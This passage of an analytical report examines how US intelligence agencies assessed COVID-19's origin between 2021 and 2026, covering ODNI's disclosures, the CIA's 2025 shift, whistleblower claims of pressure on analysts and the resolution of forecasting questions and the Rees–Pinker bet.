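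Suppose two surveyors advise a buyer against a house. If one checked only the roof and found it rotten, and the other checked only the foundations and found them cracked, the buyer has two good reasons not to buy. But if both inspected the whole house, and one thinks only the roof is bad while the other thinks only the foundations are, each has rejected the other's reason, and their agreement should persuade the buyer less.

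A laboratory origin can mean an infection during field sampling, a laboratory accident with a natural virus, or an accident with an engineered virus. If the FBI had favoured one of these and the Energy Department another, at least one of them would be wrong. The two might instead have relied on different clues to the same accident.

Nobody has published enough to tell which is closer to the truth. Both agencies took part in the same review, though, and could presumably read each other's arguments. If each had found the other's arguments convincing, both should have become more confident. But the FBI stayed at moderate confidence and the department's confidence was low, which suggests that neither gave much weight to the other's arguments.

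### The COVID-19 Origin Act

After the Journal's story, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a disclosure bill. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 1 March, three days after the story. The House passed it 419 to 0 on 10 March, with 16 members not voting, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Biden signs bipartisan COVID origins bill*. Biden signed it on 20 March.

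Congress's *COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023* gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to declassify "any and all information relating to potential links" between the Wuhan institute and the pandemic's origin. This had to include details of the institute's work with China's army, its coronavirus research, and any of its researchers who fell ill in autumn 2019. The director also had to send Congress an unclassified report of all this information, with only the redactions needed to protect intelligence sources and methods.

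The Act did not require the disclosure of evidence about the animal trade or other laboratories in Wuhan, so even full compliance would have given the public only part of the case for each origin. The vote was unanimous, but the Act's introduction states only that there is "reason to believe" the pandemic "may have originated" at the institute, which falls short of endorsing a laboratory origin.

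In his *Statement on Signing the COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023*, Biden promised to share as much as possible, consistent with his constitutional authority to withhold information whose disclosure would harm national security. That standard let him withhold more than the Act did, because disclosure can harm national security without revealing a source or a method.

### What ODNI published in June

ODNI released its report on 23 June, five days after the deadline. It was four pages long, excluding an introduction and a glossary. It named the Energy Department, the FBI and the CIA for the first time and gave the positions in the table above, but did not identify the other five agencies. ODNI dated the agencies' update to March and did not explain why the Journal had described an update with the same count in February.

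ODNI also reported that all the agencies judged that the virus was not a biological weapon, and that "almost all" judged that it was not genetically engineered. In 2021 it had written that "most" agencies held the latter view. At least one of the two agencies that had then thought the evidence insufficient may have changed its mind, but ODNI did not say so.

Most of the report was about the institute. US agencies still had no indication that it had held the virus or a close ancestor before the pandemic, and no direct evidence of an accident there that could have started the pandemic. They believed the institute first had the virus in late December 2019, when its researchers isolated it from patients' samples. Its scientists had worked with army researchers on coronaviruses, but ODNI didn't think any of those viruses could plausibly have been the source.

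ODNI also judged that some of the institute's researchers probably did not take adequate precautions with SARS-like viruses at least some of the time. As of January 2019 they were experimenting on such viruses in biosafety level 2 laboratories, the second lowest of four levels, although they had known since 2017 that these viruses could infect people directly. Poor precautions make an accident more likely but do not show that one occurred. ODNI thought a safety course that the institute ran in November 2019 was routine rather than a response to an emergency.

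The report also weakened a popular argument about the sick researchers. In February, the Journal had reported on US intelligence that three of them were ill enough in November 2019 to seek hospital care. ODNI had no indication that any researcher had been hospitalized with symptoms consistent with COVID-19. Several had been mildly ill, some with symptoms unusual for COVID-19, and some had confirmed cases of other illnesses. ODNI concluded, as it had in 2021, that the illnesses did not favor either origin.

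### Whether the report met the law's demands

In *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin*, U.S. Right to Know objected that ODNI had not named the researchers or described their symptoms, although the Act required both. Comparing the Act with ODNI's report shows that the group was right about the names and partly right about the symptoms.

| What the Act required about each sick researcher | What ODNI published |
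|---|---|
| Name | Nothing |
| Symptoms | A general description: consistent with colds or allergies |
| Date the symptoms began | "Fall 2019" |
| Role at the institute | Nothing for any individual |
| Involvement with coronavirus research | Some had studied animal respiratory viruses; ODNI could not confirm that any had handled live viruses before falling ill |
| Hospital visits | None known for COVID-like symptoms; one possible stay for a non-respiratory condition |

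ODNI said it had put the remaining information in a classified annex to protect sources and methods, and that nothing in the annex contradicted the public report. The Act permitted redactions for that purpose. A list of names could reveal how the United States learned them, for instance from a person inside the institute or from intercepted messages.

But the Act also required the director to declassify "any and all" relevant information, and ODNI published a summary instead. Redactions at least show readers where material is missing and roughly how much. The summary did not show this, and readers had to trust ODNI that the annex was consistent with the rest of the report. Many supporters of the Act had wanted outsiders to be able to test the agencies' judgments, and the report did not make that possible, whether or not it met the Act's legal requirements.

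Congress required further disclosure in a defence law signed in December 2025, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and in 2026 a witness told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the CIA had withheld records whose release the law required.

### How the confidence level got lost

The Journal gave the department's confidence level in its fifth paragraph but not in its headline. KFF Health News summarised the coverage under the headline *Energy Department Shifts Assessment On Covid Origins To ‘Likely’ Lab Leak*, which also omits the confidence level and changes "most likely" to "likely". In the agencies' official vocabulary, "likely" can be the stronger claim even though it sounds softer, because it means a probability of at least 55 per cent.

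Some commentators and politicians presented the department's view as the whole government's. Cercone and Jacobson found that Fox News had introduced a Tucker Carlson segment with the caption "Biden admin: Corona leaked from the China lab". Carlson told viewers the administration had concluded that the virus came from a Chinese military laboratory "where it was created". He later specified that he meant the Energy Department's conclusion. But the update that the Journal described had reaffirmed that the virus did not come from a weapons programme, and the institute at the centre of the theory is civilian. Representative Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, wrote that "the government" had caught up with what "Real America" already knew.

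The Act got similar treatment. Michigan Capitol Confidential described it as mentioning the institute as the pandemic's "likely source", although Congress had written "may".

ODNI's June report gives no confidence level for any agency's view of the origin, so anyone who reads only that report will see the FBI's and the Energy Department's judgments listed together as if they were equally firm. The department's "low confidence" became public through anonymous people who had read the classified update. U.S. Right to Know later wrote, incorrectly, that the June report gave both agencies' confidence levels. A forecasting question that required an agency to reach a conclusion "with at least moderate confidence" and accepted only ODNI's published reports could not have been answered from the June report for any of the eight agencies.

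## The CIA's change of position and the dispute over pressure on analysts, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 the CIA was one of two agencies that had not decided whether a natural or a research-related origin was more likely. On 25 January 2025 a spokesperson announced that the CIA "assesses with low confidence" that a research-related origin is more likely, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. The agency still thought both origins plausible and said it would keep evaluating credible new information.

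The CIA had no new intelligence, but its analysts had reexamined existing material on how the virus spread, its scientific properties, and the work and conditions in China's virology laboratories.

The Biden administration ordered this work and the Trump administration published the result. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, ordered a classified review in December 2024. He brought in outside experts to assess the intelligence and asked the agencies to form a conclusion. William Burns, Biden's CIA director, ordered the CIA's own review before he left, citing high interest among policymakers. John Ratcliffe, Trump's choice to replace him, took office on 23 January and had the assessment declassified and released two days later. Ratcliffe already favoured a laboratory origin, which in 2023 he had called "the only theory supported by science, intelligence, and common sense".

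### What the timing shows

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election |
| November 2024 | CIA leaders tell analysts to choose an origin, according to James Erdman, then a CIA officer |
| December 2024 | Sullivan orders a classified review |
| 17 January 2025 | A NIC memo includes the CIA's new position |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| 23 January 2025 | Ratcliffe becomes CIA director |
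| 25 January 2025 | The CIA announces its position |

The NIC memo became public only in June 2026, after a lawsuit, and U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes its contents. The NIC recorded the conclusion in the memo six days before Ratcliffe took office, so he cannot have ordered it as director.

The dates don't rule out other kinds of influence. CIA staff knew by November who had won the election, and soon knew what their next director believed about the virus. Some may have wanted to please him. The outgoing officials could have had motives too. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, called the late assessment "a cleanup operation" in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Chairman Paul Delivers Opening Remarks During Whistleblower Hearing on the Multi-Agency Cover-Up*. He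 thought Biden's officials wanted to leave office claiming that there was nothing left to find, but he cited no document showing this.

It is also possible that nobody pushed the analysts toward either origin. Erdman says the CIA's leaders told them they had to make a call. In the earlier example, Ben has drawn two red balls and one black from his jar. He may well say he doesn't know which colour is more likely, but if someone insists on an answer, he will say red without drawing another ball. An instruction to choose could have moved the CIA from "no position" to a low-confidence lean in the same way, provided that most of its analysts already leaned toward a laboratory. This would still be pressure, since "we can't tell" is a legitimate answer, but it would not favour either origin.

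All of these explanations predict a change between the election and the inauguration without new intelligence, so the timing can't distinguish between them. The written instructions to the analysts might, as might any dated drafts that show whether the January 2025 reasoning predated the election. The start date is also uncertain, because Erdman puts the CIA's change in November, before the review that CBS News says Sullivan ordered in December.

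The NIC wrote that new open-source information, a second look at old reporting, and talks with technical experts had led the CIA "to decide to more precisely define its position". This could mean that the CIA had finally decided to publish a view it already leaned toward, but the wording is vague enough to fit almost any other explanation.

### The count after the change

| Position | June 2023 | January 2025 |
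|---|---|---|
| Natural origin more likely | 4 elements and the NIC | 4 elements and the NIC |
| Laboratory origin more likely | The FBI and the Energy Department | The FBI, the Energy Department and the CIA |
| No position | The CIA and one unnamed element | One unnamed element |

No agency appears to have announced another change of position by early December 2026. The NIC memo confirms that the number of agencies favoring a natural origin had not fallen when the CIA changed its position. The CIA did not mention this in its announcement.

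The confidence levels are less certain than the count. According to the memo, new reporting had led two agencies to revise their confidence in some judgments. ODNI redacted the agencies' names and the reporting. The judgments could concern genetic engineering rather than the origin, and confidence could have risen or fallen. The FBI's "moderate" dates from 2021 and the Energy Department's "low" from 2023, so either may be out of date.

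The NIC also wrote that the agencies planned to have a new panel of outside experts conduct an independent study. U.S. Right to Know could not establish whether anyone ever set up the panel. In the letter that came with the memo, DiNatale (2026), the head of ODNI's records office, said the State Department had withheld some of the material.

By May 2026, the CIA had stopped including its "low confidence" in public statements, and a spokesperson said only that the agency had assessed a laboratory leak as most likely. Headlines had also left out the Energy Department's confidence level in 2023, but this time the agency itself omitted it.

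### The alleged payments to CIA analysts

The best-known allegation of pressure against concluding that the virus came from a laboratory dates from September 2023, when a whistleblower was said to have told Congress that the CIA had bribed six of seven analysts to change their conclusion. In May 2026 Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, asked Erdman, one of the CIA's harshest critics on this subject, whether this was true. Erdman answered "No," according to Rev's transcript, *COVID-19 Whistleblower Hearing*.

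Erdman explained that the analysts who supported a laboratory origin had each received an "exceptional performance award" of $1,500, which they had not expected and were upset to get. He added in writing that at least one non-specialist who favoured a natural origin had received four times as much, and he wanted someone to check whether the awards from 2020 to 2024 had favoured one side.

The bribery story also fits poorly with Erdman's account that six of the seven technical experts still favoured a laboratory origin at the end of the review. A bribe should have changed what they said, and their managers did not need to buy their agreement because they could overrule them.

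DiResta points to an internal email that ODNI released in June 2026, in which a briefer mentions the same allegation. The email gives a more mundane reason for the delay that had aroused suspicion: new information had arrived the day before publication. DiResta dates the briefing to 2021, but ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) dates the email to September 2024, so it is hard to tell which assessment the briefer meant.

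### Erdman's account of August 2021

At the time of the hearing, Erdman was a senior operations officer, whose job was to recruit spies. He has a degree in biology but was not one of the CIA's analysts of the virus's origin. From March 2025 to April 2026 he was on loan to ODNI, where he led the COVID-19 work of the Director's Initiatives Group. Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's director of national intelligence, had created this task force to declassify records and investigate the agencies. Erdman testified under oath and subpoena on 13 May 2026 to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which Paul chairs. The committee published his longer written statement the next day.

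His evidence comes from emails and documents that his group read and from other whistleblowers who told the group what they had seen. He witnessed almost none of the events himself.

For the 90-day review of 2021, he relied mostly on documents. He wrote that by February 2021 some CIA analysts trained in the life sciences leaned toward a laboratory origin, and that someone at the NIC said in an email that the CIA would probably choose that origin if it could reach a judgment. Between 12 and 17 August, the CIA changed its assessment from "lab incident" to a "non-consensus determination".

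In the hearing he put this more weakly, saying that on 12 August the CIA "was considering calling this a lab leak". On this account, the agency failed to agree on a conclusion it had been considering, rather than dropping one it had reached. This fits ODNI's public explanation in 2021 that the undecided agencies' analysts could not agree.

Nobody outside the CIA knows why the change happened. Erdman said the agency had refused to give his group the relevant documents. When Paul asked whether Anthony Fauci, then the government's leading infectious-disease scientist, had influenced the change, Erdman said Fauci had done so "significantly". Moments later he contradicted himself, saying "we have no idea why that changed".

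The emails that ODNI released in June 2026 suggest another possibility, which neither man raised: reviewers' comments on the draft may have made the CIA's analysts less sure. In July 2021 the NIC was planning to have its panel of cleared scientists, the Biological Sciences Experts Group, review the draft on 9 August, and to have other outsiders read it between 9 and 13 August. If the NIC kept to that plan, the CIA changed its mind just as the comments were coming in. But no released document links the comments to the CIA's change, and the two may have coincided only because every agency had to settle its position before the deadline.

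### The review of 2022 and 2023

Erdman's most serious charge concerns the CIA's reassessment of COVID-19's origin. He wrote that new information surfaced in 2022 and that the CIA assigned ten people to the reassessment, seven of them technical experts. According to several whistleblowers, eight of the ten supported a laboratory origin at low confidence, and one analyst held that view at medium confidence. Late that year the team sent a draft to the leaders of the CIA's Weapons and Counterproliferation Mission Center, and the CIA told the NIC that it intended to choose a laboratory origin.

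A day later, a new intelligence report appeared that allegedly contradicted the information from 2022. Managers told the team to start again. Specialists who spoke to Erdman's group said that the report did not contradict the evidence as a whole. As of March 2023, a majority of the team, including six of the seven technical experts, still favoured a laboratory origin.

Managers, none of whom was a subject expert, then changed the conclusion to "we may never precisely know the origin of SARS-CoV-2". Someone edited the draft at 1:53 a.m., and the edit history does not show who. Two analysts complained to the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity. The most senior analyst objected by email and refused to do any more work on COVID-19. Erdman says those who favoured a laboratory origin no longer work as analysts in the centre, while the managers have risen to very senior positions.

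Erdman objected to the word "precisely", which he said analysts do not use. He took it as an attempt to end the discussion. ODNI's public report of June 2023 used a similar word, describing the CIA as unable to determine the "precise origin" of the pandemic. This is consistent with Erdman's account of the wording, though it doesn't show who wrote it or why.

Managers are entitled to overrule analysts, even a majority of them. Erdman himself wrote that managers "should not be counting the number of analysts on each side", although his own case depends heavily on such counts. The two versions also weren't far apart. Most of the team claimed only low confidence, and the same evidence can support either a low-confidence lean or no position. A manager with no wish to protect China or Fauci could have thought that evidence too thin to publish.

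The managers acted improperly if, as Erdman says, they acted anonymously and at night, gave no reason that the experts could answer, and the careers of those who objected were damaged. The late intelligence report, which remains classified, is the most important missing evidence. The managers had grounds for caution if it really weakened the case for a laboratory origin, but only a pretext if it didn't.

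If Erdman is right, the CIA's analysts had by 2022 drafted roughly the conclusion the agency announced in 2025. That would explain why the change needed no new intelligence. It would also mean that the published count understated support for a laboratory origin for about two years, because the CIA's managers had set a higher threshold for taking a position than its analysts had.

Erdman also wrote that the Energy Department changed its position in January 2023 because of the same information from 2022. He did not describe that information, but his account conflicts with U.S. Right to Know's suggestion that the department had merely clarified an older view.

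### The CIA's reply and the witness's record

CIA spokesperson Liz Lyons responded before the hearing was over, calling it "dishonest political theater masquerading as a congressional hearing". She complained that the committee had subpoenaed a CIA officer without telling the agency, although he had already testified in private. She also called attempts to undermine the CIA's laboratory-leak conclusion disingenuous, although the witness thinks the agency should have reached that conclusion sooner. The part of her statement that Johnson read aloud did not address the August 2021 shift, the rewritten draft or the alleged retaliation.

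Erdman co-founded Feds For Freedom, a group that opposed vaccine mandates for federal employees. Fox News' *CIA whistleblower points finger at intelligence leaders, Fauci for 'COVID cover-up'* (2026) reports that the group backed or joined several lawsuits against government agencies, and U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency* describes it as a vocal critic of Fauci. Erdman's written statement treats the virus's origin as settled and credits "amateur internet sleuths" with getting it right before the intelligence agencies did.

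None of this makes his dates or figures false. He testified under oath, and several of his claims would be easy to check against emails, drafts and personnel records. His background is a better reason to doubt his interpretations, such as his view that every open-source paper supporting a laboratory origin met with hostility and papers on the other side did not. Nobody tested those interpretations at the hearing, where no Democratic senator asked him a question and the Republicans who did were sympathetic.

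Some of his answers were more cautious than the senators' questions. He said motives were hard to determine. He described groupthink, bureaucratic rivalry, and reluctance to say anything that might destabilise relations with China, and quoted a scientist who had told him that "nobody wanted" the laboratory conclusion. He also said, "I didn't find any smoking gun" showing that officials had covered up the origin because the United States had paid for research in Wuhan. He thought the agencies had not held back early warnings of the pandemic.

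In June 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, raised the allegations with the intelligence community's inspector general, who could obtain records that were unavailable to Erdman's group. Grassley (2026) reminded him that Erdman had accused the CIA of resisting lawful oversight and retaliating against whistleblowers.

### The NIC's vote and the President's briefing

Erdman also described how the NIC arrived at its view in 2021. According to one email, the office responsible for studying COVID-19's origin voted, and five of its six members chose a natural origin. His group found no other document that justified the position. He cited another email in which a senior NIC officer admitted that the council does not normally take an independent stance, but offered to write a paper in favour of a natural origin.

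The members may well have had reasons for their votes, since they had just spent three months organising the review and had read everyone else's arguments. But the natural-origin side has a majority only if the NIC is counted, so if Erdman's account is correct, that majority depends on the votes of six people in one office.

Another complaint concerns Biden's briefing in August 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that the White House had not invited the FBI, then the only agency that favoured a laboratory origin. ODNI replied that individual agencies do not usually attend such briefings and that the briefers had represented dissenting views fairly.

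Erdman wrote in his statement that a NIC officer gave the briefing and that one of the CIA's top scientists also attended. When Biden asked for the scientist's opinion, the scientist said that the analysis rested on five scientific pillars and that all five favoured a laboratory leak. Erdman cited no document for this exchange, but if it happened, Biden heard support for a laboratory origin from an expert whose own agency was officially undecided. He still did not hear the FBI explain why it was more confident than everyone else.

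### Pressure toward a laboratory origin

Since January 2025 the visible political pressure has instead favored the lab-leak explanation. In April 2025 the White House put up a web page titled *Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19*, which opens with an attack on "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", a March 2020 scientific paper that argued against laboratory construction. The page's title presents as fact a conclusion that the CIA had announced with low confidence about three months earlier and that most of the agencies in the count had not reached.

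Gabbard created her task force the same month to carry out Trump's executive orders. Its work on COVID-19 was therefore an investigation of career analysts on behalf of a president who had already announced his conclusion, and the officer who led it agreed with him. The group stopped work in December 2025 after a dispute over a memo on an unrelated criminal case, and ODNI dissolved it in January 2026. Erdman says that the CIA monitored the group members' computers and phones and dismissed a contractor one day after he met with the group.

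The group's COVID-19 work then passed to the NIC. Gabbard had dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy in May 2025, shortly after the NIC judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. That judgement contradicted Trump's legal case for deporting alleged members. Gabbard's office said it was removing politicised officials. The dismissals were unrelated to the virus, but anyone at the NIC who still favoured a natural origin could see that its leaders had lost their jobs after their analysts displeased the White House.

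This is evidence of an incentive, but it does not show that anyone gave in to it. It should count for about as much as the evidence that CIA analysts knew Ratcliffe's opinion in late 2024. The four agencies and the NIC have not announced a change of position since Trump returned to office, although that may only be because nobody has published a new joint assessment.

### What the documents of June 2026 contain

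On 18 June 2026, the day before she left office, Gabbard released 67 documents totaling 391 pages. ODNI headlined the release *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* and, in the accompanying text, accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. A summary in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) described US-funded research in Wuhan as "now widely viewed as the source" of an accidental leak that began the pandemic.

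ODNI also publishes the agencies' joint assessments, so a reader could easily mistake the headline for one. But it doesn't give a confidence level or an estimate of likelihood, or mention the agencies that disagree, as an assessment would. The documents don't contain an assessment that supports the headline, and DiResta found nothing in them that identifies a US-funded virus as the ancestor of the pandemic virus. The U.S. Right to Know newsroom, which has spent years suing for records on a possible laboratory leak and is not an ally of Fauci's, also judged that ODNI's press release went further than the documents.

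They do show that Fauci was in contact with the agencies, first at an expert meeting at the National Academies on 3 February 2020. ODNI (2026) released the agenda, which allots one hour to deciding what data would help scientists understand the new virus's evolutionary origins and respond to "misinformation". Erdman says that the participants, who included the FBI, generally dismissed a laboratory leak.

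The second was an online briefing on 4 June 2021, near the start of the 90-day review. According to the notes DiResta describes, Fauci worried that China's rapid cleaning of the Huanan market had destroyed evidence. He asked about sick researchers at the Wuhan institute, mentioned a paper he thought supported a natural origin, and recommended scientists for the agencies to consult.

DiResta and Erdman each report part of what happened next. DiResta quotes an official who asked on 14 July whether an intelligence study should follow "a policymaker's recommendations" about experts, and she takes this as a sign that the agencies kept their distance from Fauci. According to Erdman, the NIC officer in charge replied that Fauci counted as a subject expert, and the NIC followed his recommendations. The official had raised the right objection, and the officer in charge rejected it. But Fauci's list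 may have changed little, because according to a CIA email in the release, the agency had already met, or planned to meet, some of the scientists he named.

The same officials refused to give Fauci a more important role, as an outside reviewer of the draft. On the afternoon of 19 July 2021, one of them proposed outside reviewers and mentioned that Fauci's name had probably come up the most. The reply, sent about an hour and a half later, was "Not Fauci". Its writer explained that Fauci would be a reader of the finished paper and that many people would think he had a conflict of interest. The officials could not have rejected him so easily if he had controlled the review.

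Other emails show analysts arguing about a laboratory origin long before the 90-day review. In March 2020 a NIC official advised colleagues to set "a very high threshold" before concluding that the virus came from gain-of-function research (experiments that make a virus more infectious or dangerous). He thought natural explanations were still quite possible, but he could not imagine the Chinese not doing such research. He wanted the agencies to "pin it down hard" before they accused the institute. He said the first person he would ask was a trained coronavirus specialist who was "maybe leaning" toward gain-of-function.

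In September 2020 the agencies considered a paper by Li-Meng Yan, a virologist who had left Hong Kong and claimed the virus was made in a laboratory. A State Department official who had reviewed it with two virologists wrote that "it's nonsense". A scientist at Lawrence Livermore replied that some of the science looked credible "at first blush" and promised a detailed reading by the end of the week. Erdman complained that officials always looked for holes in the laboratory theory, which fits the first reply better than the second.

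The Livermore report of May 2020 is the most substantial new document. It listed four conditions for an accidental release of a modified virus: a close relative of the pandemic virus to start from, a method for editing coronaviruses, experiments with the human receptor the virus binds to, and biosafety failures. It judged that all the necessary conditions were present at the Wuhan institute in mid-to-late 2019. ODNI was later more cautious about the first condition, reporting in 2021 and 2023 that it had no indication that the institute held a close enough virus.

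The writers then put "equal weight" on three scenarios: natural emergence, the escape of a modified virus from a laboratory, and the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory. If these weights are probabilities, a laboratory origin has a probability of two thirds and an engineered virus one third, so the report would support calling a laboratory origin "more likely" and engineering "unlikely". But the writers may have meant only that each scenario deserved equal study, in which case the report supports neither statement.

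Erdman wrote that this report circulated widely but did not appear in any joint intelligence product in 2020, and that the NIC placed it in the classified annex of the 2021 study. He makes too much of the omission, because summaries often leave out minority views. Keeping the report secret for six years is harder to defend, since it largely concerned openly published research and readers could have judged its four conditions for themselves.

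The evidence of retaliation in the release is thin. ODNI cited an unnamed whistleblower whose account closely matches Erdman's public testimony, so the whistleblower probably does not count as a second witness. DiResta found no document supporting the claim that a contractor lost his job for speaking to Gabbard's office. The clearest reference to dismissal comes from an ODNI official who had just briefed Republican members of the House Intelligence Committee and expected them to demand "maybe that I be fired".

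Fauci testified to a Senate panel on 29 July 2026, after Paul had released a collection of diary entries, according to CBS News' *Dr. Anthony Fauci testifying to Senate panel on COVID origins* (2026). The accusation that he lied rests on his testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2024. Gabbard quoted him as answering "not to my knowledge about COVID" when asked whether he had spoken to intelligence agencies about viral research. DiResta checked the transcript and found that he immediately explained that the agencies had briefed him on possible laboratory activity. When a congressman later claimed that he had denied all contact with them, Fauci replied, "No, you heard wrong."

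### The records still in dispute

Erdman told the Senate that Gabbard was preparing about 2,000 pages for a first release and that many more existed. A month later, she released fewer than 400 pages, some of them press releases and scientific papers that were already public. The release came two days after a 180-day deadline for further disclosure that Congress had set in the defence law of December 2025.

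ODNI has since maintained that it cannot release more. In November 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reported that Erdman, now retired, disputes this. He says the intelligence reports on the virus's origin were still readable after officials redacted them. If so, ODNI could publish much of the reasoning and still protect its sources. A judge or inspector general could check this by reading the redacted versions, but the public cannot.

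| Subject | Documented | Alleged by Erdman | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CIA's position in 2025 | The NIC recorded it before Ratcliffe took office; the CIA had no new intelligence | Leaders told analysts in November 2024 that they must choose | Whether the election affected the choice |
| The CIA in August 2021 | The NIC planned outside reviews of the draft for 9 to 13 August | The CIA moved away from a laboratory origin between 12 and 17 August | Why it moved |
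| The CIA's review of 2022 and 2023 | The CIA was officially undecided in June 2023 | Eight of ten analysts leaned laboratory; managers rewrote the conclusion | What the late intelligence report contained |
| Payments to analysts | The allegation reached Congress | The analysts received $1,500 awards, which were not bribes | Whether awards favoured one side |
| The NIC's position | The NIC favoured a natural origin | Five of six members voted for it | Their reasons for voting as they did |
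| Fauci's influence | He recommended experts; officials rejected him as a reviewer | The NIC followed his recommendations | Whether any agency changed its judgment as a result |
| Pressure since 2025 | The White House declared a laboratory leak the true origin; Gabbard dismissed the NIC's leaders over another subject | The CIA monitored and obstructed Gabbard's task force | Whether any analyst changed a judgment in response |
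| Unreleased records | ODNI released 391 pages in June 2026 | Thousands more pages exist, and the reports stay readable after redaction | What they would add to the case for either origin |

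## How forecasting questions about the origin were resolved, 2020 to 2026

While the agencies argued, forecasters tried to predict what official bodies would say about the virus. Metaculus ran three such questions, and Good Judgment Open, the public site of the forecasting company Good Judgment, ran one. None of the four resolved Yes.

| Condition for Yes | Site | Opened | Deadline | Forecasters | Last forecast of Yes | Outcome |
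|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two public health agencies call a laboratory origin more likely | Metaculus | 19 February 2020 | End of 2024 | 588 | 1% | No |
| Any federal body "concludes" that the virus came from a laboratory in Hubei | Metaculus | 20 May 2021 | Before 1 June 2022 | 205 | 37% | Ambiguous |
| The intelligence community publicly calls a laboratory accident more probable | Good Judgment Open | After 27 May 2021 | Before 1 January 2022 | 294 | Unclear | No |
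| A majority of intelligence organisations support a laboratory origin over a natural one | Metaculus | 22 November 2021 | End of 2024 | 354 | 1% | No |

### Any federal body, or the whole community

The Metaculus question *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) opened six days before Biden revealed that one element of the intelligence community leaned toward a laboratory accident. By the end of August, ODNI had reported that one element held that view with moderate confidence. Forecasters were still divided when the question closed, with a combined forecast of 37 per cent and the middle half ranging from 25 to 45 per cent.

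On 8 December 2021 Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, nearly six months before the deadline and eleven weeks before forecasting was due to end. Metaculus gives no explanation, and the moderators' reason is unknown. Little can be inferred about it from the label, because Metaculus had not yet made annulment a separate outcome.

The question's wording would have been hard to apply regardless of the moderators' reasoning. The FBI is a federal body, but it is debatable whether an agency "concludes" something when it judges it most likely with moderate confidence. The phrase "in a lab in Hubei" is also narrower than the agencies' category, which includes infections during field sampling in other provinces.

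"Any body" could also include Congress. In December 2024, long after the question had closed, a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory accident was the most likely origin. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, someone cited the subcommittee's report as evidence that "the US government has ruled" for a laboratory leak. The Manifold market *TRUE or FALSE* tracks opinion on that claim and never resolves. Its price was 56 per cent, but it had only five traders, so the price shows little beyond their disagreement.

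Summaries by outsiders can make the agencies sound more certain than they were. *Muddy Waters* (2024), a pandemic report from the Bush School at Texas A&M University, states that the Energy Department and the FBI "assessed that the SARS-CoV-2 emerged from a lab-associated incident", leaving out ODNI's qualifier "most likely". A moderator relying on the summary would have found it easier to decide that the word "conclude" applied than one relying on ODNI's text.

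Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2022, will the US Intelligence Community publicly state that* closed 24 days after Metaculus made its ruling, and it resolved No. The agencies' positions were the same in both cases, but Good Judgment Open had asked about a public statement by the Intelligence Community, which had made no such statement.

The question's background also made it hard to read "the community" as meaning any one element. It quoted ODNI's statement of 27 May, in which one element already leaned toward a laboratory accident. If that element's view had been enough, the answer would have been Yes before anyone made a forecast. The background also linked to Directive 203, so forecasters could look up what the agencies meant by likelihood and confidence.

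The question attracted 761 forecasts on Good Judgment Open, about a third more than the site's average for older questions. The site's results list 0 per cent beside Yes and 100 per cent beside No, but these figures may be the outcome rather than the crowd's last forecast.

### A majority of the organisations

Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021) opened a few weeks after ODNI released its 17-page assessment, when one intelligence organization favoured a laboratory origin. Two did when the question resolved on 1 January 2025, and the CIA became the third on 25 January.

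The majority in the title could be of the eight elements that took part in the review or of all 18 in the community. This ambiguity didn't affect the outcome because two elements are well short of half of either group. The answer would still have been No even if Metaculus had waited for the CIA's announcement.

The final forecast of 1 per cent was far below most estimates of the probability that the virus came from a laboratory. In early 2024, for instance, a panel of experienced forecasters put that probability at 25 per cent. The two figures are compatible, because someone could think a laboratory origin quite likely and still be nearly certain that three more agencies wouldn't endorse it by a particular date.

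### The health agencies and a $400 bet

A Metaculus user called Tamay wrote the oldest of the four questions in the first weeks of the pandemic. Tamay cited a paper by two Chinese scientists, who thought the virus had probably come from a laboratory in Wuhan, and also cited a virologist who saw no evidence of genetic engineering. In July 2021 someone added a note to the background pointing out that the virologist's remark ruled out only genetic modification, not other kinds of laboratory origin.

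Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later used a Metaculus question to settle a bet. In 2017 Rees had bet Pinker $400 that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. COVID-19 caused more than enough casualties, so the result depended on where the virus came from, and the terms of the bet included no way to decide that.

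Pinker (2024) wrote in *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, that neither he nor Rees had expected events to be "so causally ambiguous". They agreed that Rees would win if the virus came from a laboratory, and that the early consensus for a natural origin was too weak to settle the bet for Pinker. They put off the decision until they found a Metaculus question with a criterion and a deadline.

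*Wuhan wager*, by the science writer Matt Ridley in The Spectator, gives the terms of Rees's bet, which match those of Tamay's question. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The list included the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the World Health Organization (WHO), and the Chinese, German and Japanese agencies.

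Ridley, who thinks the virus probably leaked from a laboratory, went through the list in December 2024 and found that none of the agencies had expressed a view. He expected that the Chinese agency never would, and thought the WHO would follow China. Public Health England had closed. He blamed "bureaucratic inertia" for the other agencies' silence, though it isn't obvious that a disease-control agency should publish odds on a question that depends partly on secret intelligence.

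Pinker won because the agencies stayed silent. But he told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak, which would have made him lose, at 0.6. In his letter he conceded that winning the bet did not resolve the scientific question.

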